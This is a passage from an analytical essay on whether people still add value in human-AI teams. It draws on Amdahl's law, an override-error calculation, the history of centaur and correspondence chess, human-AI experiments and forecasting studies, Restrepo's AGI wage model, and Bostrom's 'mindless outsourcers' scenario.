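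Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes how a slow component limits the speed of a whole system. If a fraction *s* of the original working time can't be sped up, and everything else runs *k* times faster, the whole job runs 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times faster. Suppose a campaign takes Ruth's office 100 hours, and Ruth spends one of them making decisions. Machines that are a thousand times faster would finish the other 99 hours' work in about six minutes, so the campaign would take an hour and six minutes, about 91 times faster than before. Even with infinitely fast machines it would take an hour, so it can't run more than 100 times faster as long as that 1 per cent of the original time has to stay human. A rival office without people has no such limit, and with the same thousand-times-faster machines it would finish in six minutes.

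The cap is much lower when people do more of the work. If a computer had instantly done the preparation that filled 85 per cent of Licklider's thinking time, he would have worked less than seven times faster.

This is the opposite of the human part fading into insignificance. In the office with the thousandfold machines, Ruth's brain does a tiny share of the processing but accounts for about 91 per cent of the time. Everyone else would spend most of the day waiting for her, so they would notice her more and more.

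The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raised this worry in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's Neuralink 'Incredible Technology' Can Make Humans 'Superhuman,' Says AI Expert*. He supports implants for disabled people and thinks joining a person to an advanced AI could make them superhuman at first. But he thinks the combination is worth keeping only while both sides contribute. Once he is no longer smarter or more creative than the machine, he said, "the system finds me as a biological bottleneck".

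The roboticist Michael Milford had made a similar argument in a 2017 article for The Conversation, after Elon Musk suggested that people might avoid irrelevance by merging with machines. Milford accepted that a brain might at first handle tasks the algorithms could not, such as decisions that depend on context. But as the technology improved, there might be less reason to keep people in the loop, since technology was developing faster than the brain "by a million to one". He also described a difficulty unrelated to speed. People might stay on to check that a machine's decisions are ethical, but it is unclear how they could do so when the machine draws on more data than any brain can comprehend.

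Both arguments combine two claims, that the person is slow and that the person adds nothing, but Amdahl's law supports only the first. If Ruth's hour of deciding improves the campaign, the rival office produces a worse campaign faster. If her hour adds nothing, the office can drop it, which also removes the limit on its speed. The law shows how much keeping her limits that speed, but whether she is worth keeping depends on her marginal contribution and on how much a faster competitor can hurt the office.

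The human fraction can also change. The machines could prepare the next campaign while Ruth thinks about the current one, or she could look at one letter in a hundred, or spend her hour directing a campaign a thousand times larger. These arrangements avoid the cap by spreading her attention over more work, so she decides less about each piece.

Kitamura formalizes a limit that is harder to avoid. He assumes that any processing that directly determines whether a person has consented must take place in that person's own brain. A machine can do the rest and exchange information with the brain, but only as much as the brain's capacity allows. So the combined system's capacity can grow without limit while how much the person can genuinely consent to stays capped. The result depends heavily on the opening assumption. A defender of cognitive extension might reply that a well-integrated machine could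 do some of the consenting too.

### Whether a faster connection would help

Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly in the hope that more bandwidth between brain and machine would let people keep up with AI. Current implants have not come close to the natural rate. Harrell's produces 56 words a minute, which is about five characters or roughly 5 bits per second, half the output of the fast typist. This is an enormous gain for him, but someone who can already speak or type would gain nothing from it.

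Better implants may not close that gap. Jiang distinguishes between how much neural activity a device records, how much a computer can decode from it, and how much of the result the user means to express. Adding electrodes directly increases the activity recorded and makes decoding more accurate and reliable, but the resulting stream of words or commands may still carry only tens of bits per second, because a person has to form each intention before a device can read it. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through a Neuralink device with very many channels might eventually match a phone call. Scientific American concludes that Musk would probably be disappointed even if he succeeded.

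A decoder could go faster by acting on words before the user has settled on them. Jiang expects some real gains from such prediction. But a brain prepares many words and movements that it then suppresses, and a device that sent them out without the user's confirmation would be reporting brain activity instead of letting someone speak. If Ruth's software acted on decisions it predicted from her neural activity, it would save her time in the same way as the program that predicted her verdicts, by no longer waiting for her to decide.

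The philosopher Nick Bostrom had similar doubts in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Surgery is risky, and healthy people can get most of an implant's benefits from devices outside the body. The retina already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and a large area of cortex is adapted to interpreting them. Sending in more data would not make people think faster unless the parts of the brain that make sense of it also improved. Those parts make up nearly the whole brain, so he argued that upgrading them would amount to building an artificial general intelligence. Jiang adds that skills such as playing the piano can't simply be copied into the brain, because they depend on the player's own hands, senses and practice, though he leaves open whether facts could be.

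So a faster connection would raise the limit without removing it. If Ruth spends forty minutes of her hour reading and dictating and twenty minutes deciding, a perfect implant might save the forty minutes. The maximum speedup for the office's campaigns would then rise from 100 times to 300 times. To go further, someone would have to speed up the deciding.

Gradual replacement alone would leave Ruth thinking exactly as slowly as before her operation. Functional duplicates would have to match the timing of the tissue they replace, because neurons respond to when signals arrive as well as to which signals arrive. Kurzweil's claim in *The Six Epochs* that a brain built from 2004 circuitry could think at least a million times faster applies only after engineers have changed the speed of the parts. The parts would then no longer be duplicates, so an argument that Ruth survives because each part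 behaves just like the original would not cover the change.

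## What a human adds to a human-machine team

Ruth's office loses time whenever it waits for her, so the wait is worth it only if her decisions improve the campaigns. Whatever measure the office chooses, her marginal contribution is the result of a subtraction:

marginal contribution = value of the team's work − value of the machine's work alone

When people report that AI helps them, they are often comparing the team with the person working alone. That comparison measures what the software adds, which can be a lot even when the person makes the software's work worse. Ruth might write much better letters with the software than without it, even though the software would write still better ones on its own.

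### How a person can make a machine worse

According to a simple argument, Ruth can never make the team do worse than the software alone. She sees the software's answer before she decides, so if she has no better idea, she can accept it and the team will do exactly as well as the software.

This shows that Ruth can avoid doing harm by accepting every answer the software gives. It doesn't show that she will do so, and if she did, she would add nothing. To add anything, she has to overrule the software sometimes, and since she can't be certain which of its answers are wrong, she will overrule some that are right.

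Suppose the software looks up 1,000 statutes and gets 10 of them wrong. Ruth checks the answers and overrides 30. She corrects 6 errors but replaces 24 right answers with wrong ones, so the number of errors rises from 10 to 28. Ruth is a fairly good checker, who catches 60 per cent of the errors and leaves nearly 98 per cent of the right answers alone. But there are 99 right answers for every wrong one, so overriding even a small share of the right ones can add more errors than she removes.

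In general, let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the person catches and corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that she overturns. The team's error rate is then *e* − *ce* + *w*(1 − *e*), and the person reduces errors only if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

For Ruth the left side is 0.006 and the right side is 0.024.

The condition gets harder to meet as machines improve. Suppose Ruth still catches 60 per cent of the errors. If the software gets one answer in ten wrong, she helps as long as she overturns fewer than one right answer in 15. At one error in a hundred, the limit is one right answer in 165, and at one in a thousand it is one in 1,665. At the rates in the example, she improves the results only if the software is wrong more than about 4 per cent of the time. Below that, she makes them worse, even if she does her job as well as before. She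 would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors, since the mistakes that remain in better software are likely to be harder to spot.

The calculation gives every error equal weight. If each of the 6 errors that Ruth corrected would have harmed the office more than four times as much as each of the 24 she introduced, her overrides were worthwhile. An office might accept her overrides for this reason if it feared that a single bad letter could be ruinous.

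Ruth could also check only the answers the software flags as doubtful and accept the rest without looking. Suppose it flags 50 of 1,000 answers, including 8 of its 10 errors. Its error rate on those 50 is 16 per cent, so Ruth could overturn up to about one in nine of the right answers among them before she introduced more errors than she fixed. The benefit depends on how accurate the flags are.

### Cyborg periods

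If machines keep improving at a task and people don't, a field may go through three stages. At first, people working alone do better than machines. A cyborg period follows, in which people with machines outperform both people alone and machines alone. In the final AI period, machines alone do better than people alone and about as well as any team. Some fields may never reach the last stage, and others may skip the cyborg period or pass through it quickly.

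Different fields would stop needing people at different times, and the order could matter a great deal. If AI research stopped needing people while diplomats still took months to reach an agreement, machines might change faster than governments could respond.

The end of a cyborg period is hard to date because a person's contribution may become very small without reaching zero. One test is whether the money spent on the person would improve results more if it were spent on computing. Suppose a chess player slightly improves a chess program's results, but spending the same money on processors would improve them more. The field is then in its AI period for practical purposes, even though the player still helps the program on its original hardware. Under this test, the answer depends on wages and chip prices, so a cyborg period could end just because computing got cheaper.

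### Chess with a computer partner

Chess players have tried every stage of this sequence. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, had the idea of playing with a computer instead of against one, which he called "advanced chess". *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes a 1998 match in León, Spain, in which he and Veselin Topalov each used a PC. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. With them, the two drew 3–3, and Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Because both players had computers, the match couldn't show what either man added to his PC.

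In 2005, the Playchess website held a "freestyle" tournament that people and computers could enter in any combination. Two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). With four teams left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. Then two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the event with three ordinary computers. In the final they beat a grandmaster, who had computers and a strong colleague of his own, by 2.5–1.5, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Some of their opponents in the tournament had ratings a thousand points higher than theirs.

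The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each explored some of the continuations, and then they compared the engines' evaluations of the best ones. They had studied how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position, and they watched for the horizon effect, in which a program misses something that happens just beyond the point where it stops calculating. In the decisive game, nearly every engine recommended a pawn move on move 23. They moved their queen instead, to hinder their opponent's only sensible plan.

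Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong player with a machine and a worse one. To meet the override condition, Cramton and Stephen had to overrule an engine mostly when it was wrong. Knowing the engines' weaknesses helped them do that, even if they weren't better at chess than the engines. But this evidence comes from one tournament, and the final lasted four games.

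The advantage was already shrinking two years later. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth event. The machine finished only sixth in the final, which a team led by the programmer Vasik Rajlich won (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). The series ended in 2008 after eight events, according to *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, so it provides no evidence about the much stronger engines that came later.

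The economist Tyler Cowen had used these teams, known as centaurs, as a model for the future of work, but by 2013 he was less sure. His blog post *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) says that the best teams still beat computers alone in ninety-minute chess games around 2008. Some commentators had since come to think that people no longer added anything at that speed, though they still helped when they had a day for each move. With less time, a person's attempts to improve on the computer's play might add only noise or do harm.

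*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes a harsher verdict from the independent writer Gwern. He thought that the centaur era in chess had lasted barely a decade, and would have been shorter if researchers had not lost interest in computer chess after Deep Blue. He gave it a year at best in the board game Go. He called it irresponsible to have used centaurs as a reason not to worry about unemployment, since engines were obviously going to keep improving. One reader objected that games with complete information and limited options do not generalise so easily to everything people do. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov had made the same generalisation when they liked its conclusion. That is a fair criticism of them, but it does not answer the objection.

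Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes how a program took over the human's job in centaur chess. That job had mostly been to decide which engine to follow when the engines disagreed, the skill that won the 2005 tournament. Later the engines became so strong that, for years, this no longer made sense. When engines built on different principles made the choice worthwhile again, a program could make it.

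### Correspondence chess

People had the best chance of remaining useful in correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider a move and may use any engine they like. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, defends the human role in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023). His two servers can together evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, but he argues that they are still nowhere near good enough to choose the moves. He thinks engines are weakest at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place.

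Edwards's best example is a game he won in 2017 against the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12 he played a bishop move that engines had rejected for years because it appears to lose a knight. Left to itself, an engine would go on rejecting it for days. But when Edwards had the engine analyze the position four moves later, where White can sacrifice the bishop, it found that White was winning. He knew where to look because he had once written a book about that kind of sacrifice.

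However, the example predates the engines that Edwards faced by the end of his championship. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he writes that neural-network engines changed everything within about two years. He won the title on a tie-break with two wins and fourteen draws, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Only 17 of the 136 games in that final had a winner, and one player lost 13 of those. The other sixteen finalists drew 116 of their 120 games against each other. Against one opponent, Edwards worked out a plan to force the black pawns forward step by step. He gave it up because it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50.

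The next final, played from November 2022 to 11 August 2025, went further, with 126 draws and 10 wins (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). All ten wins were against the former world champion A. S. Dronov and followed his sudden death. The ten winners drew all their other games and shared the title. Organisers had already started the following final in December 2024, with fifteen players because they couldn't find seventeen who were qualified and willing. At lower levels, however, about 6 per cent more people entered the federation's tournaments for earning titles in 2024 than in 2023.

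The draws show that no finalist could add enough to their engines to beat another finalist who also had engines. They don't quite show that the finalists added nothing, because no engine entered alone. Edwards dismisses the claim that anyone could draw with champions by running the free engine Stockfish on a laptop, and challenges those who make it to prove it. An easy test would be to enter the tournament and always play the engine's first choice.

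If perfect play leads to a draw, as many players suspect, such an entrant might well draw every game. A person could still understand the positions better than the engine, but their marginal contribution, measured by results, would be zero because the results could not improve.

Edwards also provides some evidence on whether more computing power could replace what people add. He says Russian players finished near the bottom of a team championship mainly because sanctions had cut them off from powerful computers. If he is right, hardware mattered more than skill at that level, at least for a while. But three of the ten players who shared the title in 2025 were Russian, so by then any shortage of hardware wasn't making them lose games.

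### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Outside chess, researchers can test people alone, a machine alone, and the two together on the same task. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched 5,126 papers for experiments that measured all three, and found 106. These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and few involved anything like a current language model, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

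On average, the teams did worse than the human or the machine alone, whichever was better. The difference was 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) in Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. By convention this is a small effect. The teams did better than people working alone, by 0.64, but that figure measures what the machines added to the people.

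The results depended on whether the person or the machine was better at the task alone. Where the machine was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54, a medium-sized effect. Where people were better, the teams beat them by 0.46, and must have beaten the machine by more. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same interface and people from the same pool. The machine was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the teams 69 per cent, 4 points below the machine alone. On the birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and the teams 90 per cent, 17 points above the machine alone. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong.

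The kind of task mattered too. When people had to choose among fixed options, the teams fell short of the better partner by 0.27. When they had to create something such as a text or image, the teams beat the better partner by 0.19. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks combine inspiration with routine filling-in, which the two partners can share. In most of the decision experiments, the machine gave a complete answer and a person then accepted or overruled it, as Ruth does with the statutes. Only three experiments assigned people and machines separate parts of the task in advance. On average, those teams did better than either partner alone, but there were too few results to rule out chance.

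Neither explanations nor statements of the machine's confidence made a significant difference to the teams. This result counts against the idea that people can rely on a machine's warnings to know when to step in. People might still do better with more accurate warnings, or if they had to accept every answer that came without one.

This average predicts little about any particular team, because the experiments' results varied far more than chance would explain. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that one partner can't do alone. Casey Harrell's speech decoders produce nothing without him, so his marginal contribution is the system's entire output, but a study of his speech would not have qualified.

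### Forecasting, medicine and research

More recent evidence comes from forecasting, where forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, the neuroscientist Vivienne Ming (2026) describes asking people in Berkeley, California, to forecast 30 events that were also the subject of bets on the prediction market Polymarket. The events all resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. In the study, 78 people worked in teams of three, some without AI and some with one of four language models, and each person gave their own probabilities. Ming measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened, multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better. Giving a 70 per cent chance to an event that happens scores 9, and always answering 50 per cent scores 25.

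Ming sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they used it. "Automators" adopted the AI's answer, "validators" used the AI to check a guess they had already made, and "cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it.

| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket's prices | – | 3.5 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 5.5 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
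| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |

People who had a model scored about 13.6 on average, far worse than the models alone and only slightly better than people without AI. So most people made the models' forecasts worse. The validators would have scored better by answering 50 per cent every time. Only the cyborgs improved on the models, and they beat even the two best, which scored 4.6. According to notes on how they worked, the cyborgs looked for events that might upset a forecast, while the model used only the available data.

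This result comes from a pilot study, but if it held up, it would be good evidence that some people still add something in forecasting. Ming found that curiosity, intellectual humility and a habit of taking other people's perspectives mattered more than intelligence. She first described the study in the Wall Street Journal, according to Slashdot's *Is AI Cannibalizing Human Intelligence?*, and then released it in July 2026 as a preprint without peer review. A replication is still in preparation. The positive result rests on nine people, who may have come from as few as three teams, and the difference between them and the models' average narrowly missed statistical significance. Nobody assigned the styles, so Ming can't tell whether the cyborgs' method produced their accuracy or they were just better forecasters. She also didn't control when people forecast relative to the market, and a later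 forecast can draw on more news.

The numbers are a little odd. The people without AI had very similar scores, although with only ten questions each, luck alone would normally spread them out more. Ming also excluded one person for a score below zero, which is impossible for an average of squares and suggests a mistake in the data. Two of the four models were small, with 8 billion parameters each, so the comparison is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

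An earlier experiment combined people and machines through a market. According to PREreview, a site where researchers review preprints, 97 researchers took part in markets on whether published findings would replicate. In the mixed markets, they traded alongside automated agents trained on earlier replication studies. With a few exceptions, these markets predicted as well as or better than markets of agents alone. A market may protect a machine from bad advice better than a human veto does, because people with nothing to add need not trade, and others can profit by correcting those who are wrong. However, the experiment took place in 2023 and tested only five outcomes in each discipline.

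The evidence on medical diagnosis is mixed. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* lists it among the tasks in the older experiments at which AI alone beat both people and teams. Ming cites a 2025 paper by Zöller and colleagues whose title states the opposite result, *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. The two findings are compatible, because pooling several diagnoses of a vignette (a written description of a case) is different from letting one doctor overrule one machine. If doctors and machines tend to make different mistakes, pooling can cancel out some of those mistakes, even when the doctors are less accurate on average.

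A hospital would also need to weigh errors by severity. Overriding the machine may be worthwhile even if it increases the number of errors, for example if a doctor catches one missed cancer but orders five unnecessary scans. A doctor examining a patient can also notice things that nobody wrote in the record, whereas in a vignette the doctor and the machine read the same text.

Some tasks in AI research are easy to score, and others are very hard. An engineer who wants a program to run faster can time each version, and an AI agent can try a great many versions without help. But it may take years to find out whether a research question was a good choice. Counting how often researchers step in doesn't show how much they are needed, though some people treat it as a sign of this. If engineers intervened in half of an agent's tasks, they might have rescued most of those tasks, or they might have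 interrupted work that was going well. To find out, the laboratory would have to leave the agent alone on a random selection of tasks and compare the results. This would measure what the interventions added, but not what people added by choosing the tasks.

### Which fields resemble chess

Chess has several features that helped machines overtake people and then human-machine teams. The aim never changes, both players can see the whole position, and every game ends with an undisputed result. Programs can also play millions of games against themselves and learn from each. Many office tasks share some of these features. Looking up statutes has right answers that someone can check, and so does spotting fake reviews if the investigators know who wrote them. In such work, a person who overrules the machine must meet the condition that Ruth failed to meet, and it gets harder to meet each time the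 software improves.

Forecasting is a less clear case. Its results are undisputed but arrive slowly, and the relevant information is scattered around the world, so a person may know something that no model has access to. This advantage could last longer than any advantage in reasoning, though it shrinks as models get better access to news and records.

Ruth's choice of campaigns is much less like chess. An official may have told her privately that a bill is about to fail, and the software can't use that information unless she provides it. Members of her organisation may disagree about whether a quick victory on a small issue is better than a slow one on a large issue, and counting errors won't settle that. The office also can't run the same campaign twice, once with her decisions and once without, so it could go on for years without finding out whether her marginal contribution is large,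 zero or negative.

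## Economic value and competitive pressure

Ruth may be worth employing even if the software does everything better than she does. She could make its letters worse by overruling it, but as long as the software's time is limited, she could still help by doing another job and freeing it for other work.

Suppose an office's server can produce 100 letters or 50 briefing notes in an hour, while Ruth can produce one letter or five notes. The server is available for ten hours a day, and the office needs 100 notes a day and as many letters as it can get. Without Ruth, the server spends two hours on notes and eight on letters, and the office sends 800 letters. If Ruth spends ten hours on notes, she writes 50. The server then needs only one hour for the other 50, and the office sends 900 letters. If she spent the day on letters instead, she would add only ten.

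Economists say that Ruth has a comparative advantage in notes. The server time needed for one note could produce two letters, but in the time Ruth takes to produce a note, she could produce only a fifth of a letter. David Ricardo made the principle famous in 1817 by explaining why a country that is worse at producing everything can still gain from trade.

Comparative advantage means Ruth's work is worth something, but it may not be worth much. The server could write in six minutes the five notes she writes in an hour, so an hour of her time is worth six minutes of server time. If servers rent for $200 an hour, her hour is worth $20. If the rental price falls to $20 an hour, her hour is worth $2.

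The arrangement ends when employing and supporting Ruth costs more than her work is worth. The office has to send her work and check what she does. If this takes more than six minutes of server time for every hour she works, the office loses money by employing her, even if she works for free. An office that spends almost nothing on managing her might be willing to pay $2 an hour, but she couldn't cover food and heating with that. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers bought tractors, but their work no longer covered the cost of their hay and stables. Unlike horses, people can have savings or pensions, so they can survive after their work loses its value. People's living costs could also rise, for example if data centres outbid farmers for land and energy.

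### When computers can do every job

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of economically valuable work with compute, his word for computing resources. For each kind of work, the amount done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *L* is the human labour spent on it, *Q* is the compute spent on it, and *α* is the compute needed to do what one person does in a given time. Total output depends on the amounts of all the kinds of work, and Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output.

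He also assumes that *α* is finite for every kind of work and that total compute grows without limit. He covers physical work by counting the energy machines use as well as their compute. He covers therapy and nursing by supposing that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch.

Some of this work is bottleneck work, meaning that output can grow without limit only if the amount of such work or the value of an additional unit of it does too. Restrepo's suggested examples are food and energy production, science, decision-making and national security. The rest of the work is supplementary, and its amount and value can both stay bounded while output grows without limit. His examples include crafts, hospitality, design, the work of judges and perhaps that of academic economists.

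He shows that computers will eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people grew food, for example, the amount of farm work could not keep growing, because the model has a fixed number of people. Compute would go on expanding the rest of the economy, so an extra hour of farm work would become more and more valuable. But a finite amount of compute could do that hour's work, and compute doesn't become more valuable as it becomes more plentiful. Eventually it would be profitable to move some compute into farming, though people might go on farming alongside the machines. By contrast, an extra hour of supplementary work may never become valuable enough to justify the compute, so firms may leave some of that work entirely to people.

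This is compatible with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which suggests that people and machines should divide the work between them but requires only one of them to specialise. Restrepo's slides give a hypothetical example in which AI produces bread and people produce wine. As compute grew, there would be more and more bread but no more wine, so it would make sense for AI to produce wine too. Likewise, in the example of Ruth's office, she wrote only notes, while the server wrote both notes and letters.

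### Why wages stop growing

Once computers do some of every kind of work, an hour of human work is interchangeable with the compute that would do the same job. People are then worth most in whichever of their tasks would take the most compute to reproduce. Restrepo calls this amount the compute-equivalent of their skill. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *C*)

where *Q* is now all the compute in the economy, *C* is the sum of all the workers' compute-equivalents, and *A* is the output from one more unit of compute. Before AGI, people and machines may multiply each other's output, as a driver and an engine do. Once a computer can drive, the driver merely saves the cost of the computer, so the two contributions add up.

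A worker's wage in this economy is *A* times her compute-equivalent. An employer who had to pay more would use compute instead, and one who paid less would lose her to a rival. So wages settle at a positive level and stay there however much the economy grows. When firms have not automated someone's supplementary work, that person earns less than their compute-equivalent, since otherwise firms would profit from automating it.

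Restrepo doesn't calculate a wage in money, but his figures allow an illustration. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. Suppose there are ten billion workers, each with a compute-equivalent of 10^16 operations a second, and that this much compute produces output worth $40,000 a year. Each worker then earns $40,000 a year, however much compute there is:

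| Total compute (operations a second) | Annual wage | Annual output per worker | Labour's share of income | Fall in output if half the workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $40,000 | $80,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 10^28 | $40,000 | $4 million | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10^30 | $40,000 | $400 million | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Labour's share of income tends to zero because total income keeps growing while wages don't. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second. At that level, labour would receive about one part in 10^28 of all income, and nearly all the rest would go to the owners of compute.

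The first row already assumes 100,000 times as much compute as his figure for the present. The brain's capacity is also only a rough guide to the compute-equivalent, since a pocket calculator does arithmetic with far less computing power than a brain. If programs could do everything Ruth does with a thousandth of the compute needed for other people's work, she would earn $40 a year.

Restrepo argues, however, that total wages could not fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and go back to the old methods. With constant returns to scale, they would produce as much per person as the whole workforce used to. This would raise total output, but he assumes that competition has already made output as high as it can be. So total wages must be at least as high as before, though some people's wages may fall. He concedes that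 the argument fails if the people in the zone need land or some other finite resource that the AI economy also wants. The model also leaves out the cost of keeping workers alive, so it can't show whether any worker could live on her wage.

### What "not missed" means

Restrepo's title refers to the share of output that would be lost if people stopped working. He writes that if half of people stopped working today, the economy would collapse. In the last row of the table, output would fall by 0.005 per cent. The absolute loss is about $200 trillion a year in every row, but it becomes a smaller share of total output.

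People who are "not missed" in this sense may still have jobs and produce useful things. In a July 2025 draft, Restrepo claimed that no one would notice if half the population stopped working. The October version sensibly omits this claim. If a restaurant closed, its regular customers would notice, even if the national accounts barely changed.

People would not be needed for future growth either. When only people can do science, progress depends on the number of scientists. If computers can do all scientific work, Restrepo finds that output grows at 1 + 1/*β* times the growth rate of compute, where *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and *β* is 2, output grows by 30 per cent a year, even if the population shrinks.

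All of this concerns people as workers. The function that turns work into output also represents what consumers want, so the model has no measure of output for a world without people and can't show that the machines could keep themselves running in one.

### Objections to the model

Commenting on the paper in *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether compute can replace every kind of work. They argue that people watch athletes partly because the athletes are human, so no amount of compute would produce the same thing. But they add that this may matter little for growth, because output can keep rising as long as AI automates enough kinds of work.

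Restrepo takes up the same objection in his slides. He doubts that work valued for cultural reasons could be a bottleneck, since it would have to compete with entertainment made by AI. Even if everyone considered some form of art infinitely valuable, he argues, only a few people would earn growing wages from it. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that labour's share would tend to zero. If people always spent a tenth of their income on live human performers, the performers as a group would receive a tenth of all income, however rich the economy became, though a few stars might take most of it.

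Thompson and colleagues also doubt the assumption of constant returns. Shortages of materials such as rare earth minerals, which neither workers nor computers can readily make, might limit growth. As people get richer, they also spend more of their money on health care, entertainment and education, and some want work that lets them be creative or keep learning. Restrepo partly answers the point about scarce resources. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and he argues that even if it did not, the total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That total could rise without benefiting workers who own no land.

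Thompson and colleagues' doubts about the benefits to workers seem more serious. Restrepo compares an economy that has AGI with one that has no automation at all, but today's economy is already partly automated. Workers could therefore be better off than they would be without any automation and still be worse off than they are today. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that wages have fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. Restrepo also assumes that workers are paid what their work is worth, but Thompson and colleagues point out that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to pay them less.

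Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. His critics reply that annual improvement in microprocessors slowed from 52 per cent between 1994 and 2003 to 4 per cent between 2015 and 2018. They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that people would remain cheaper than automation for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Slower growth in compute would only delay Restrepo's results. But if automation remained too expensive to justify building more computers, compute might stop growing, and then labour's share need not tend to zero.

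The transition could also hurt some workers suddenly. If compute limits automation, Restrepo expects firms to automate gradually and wages to adjust smoothly. If the limit is inventing the programs that do the work, people whose work nobody can yet automate may earn a large premium, but they lose it as soon as someone automates the last of their tasks.

### The mindless outsourcers

In Restrepo's economy, inefficient workers simply earn less. They could disappear altogether if efficient ones could copy themselves. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines this happening to uploads, in a scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers". It depends on four premises:

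1. Engineers can separate the functions of a mind and connect them to parts of other minds.
2. The parts have standard interfaces, so an upload can use parts from many suppliers.
3. Buying a function is cheaper than keeping one's own.
4. Uploads who keep their own functions lose out to those who buy them.

Bostrom imagines uploaded minds that start by paying a firm called Arithmetic-Modules Inc. to do their arithmetic. Then they hire a module to put their thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to read their goals and manage their lives. Each purchase saves money. He expects pressure towards standard interfaces because a module that works with many others is more productive. Other modules could translate between competing standards. In the end there may be no human-like minds, and perhaps nothing conscious. He presents this as a possibility, to undermine confidence that evolution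 will keep producing good outcomes.

The fourth premise needs explaining because many people today do things inefficiently without dying out. Bostrom compares uploads who keep their own functions to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, but uploads, unlike the gardeners, can copy themselves. Suppose a hobbyist upload costs $10 a day to run, one that outsources its functions costs $8, and both earn $12. Both can afford to make copies, and as the copies compete for work, their pay falls. Once it drops below $10, the hobbyists can still do useful work, but it no longer covers their running costs. The outsourcers keep multiplying until pay reaches $8. Bostrom thinks such a population could double within days, far faster than an economy could grow.

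He also considers a milder outcome, in which the hobbyists survive, perhaps without declining in number, but own a shrinking share of the world's wealth. This could happen if they had legally protected property. He still calls it a disaster, because the outsourcers would use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. That judgement depends on caring how much of the universe such lives fill, and someone who cares only about the people who already exist might find the outcome acceptable.

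Some apparently useless activities might survive because they show something about the people who do them. Only a fit peacock can grow a large tail, and telling good jokes may also be hard to fake. Bostrom doubts that this would protect much, because an auditor who could inspect an uploaded mind directly would provide the same information with fewer resources.

### Outsourcing by people with brains

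Ruth can stop doing arithmetic, but she can't remove the part of her brain that does it. She has to feed her whole brain whichever parts she uses, so outsourcing saves her time but doesn't reduce her upkeep. She also can't exchange parts of her thinking as freely as uploads could, because she has to read a program's output or receive it through a slow implant. And she remains conscious while a program plans her day.

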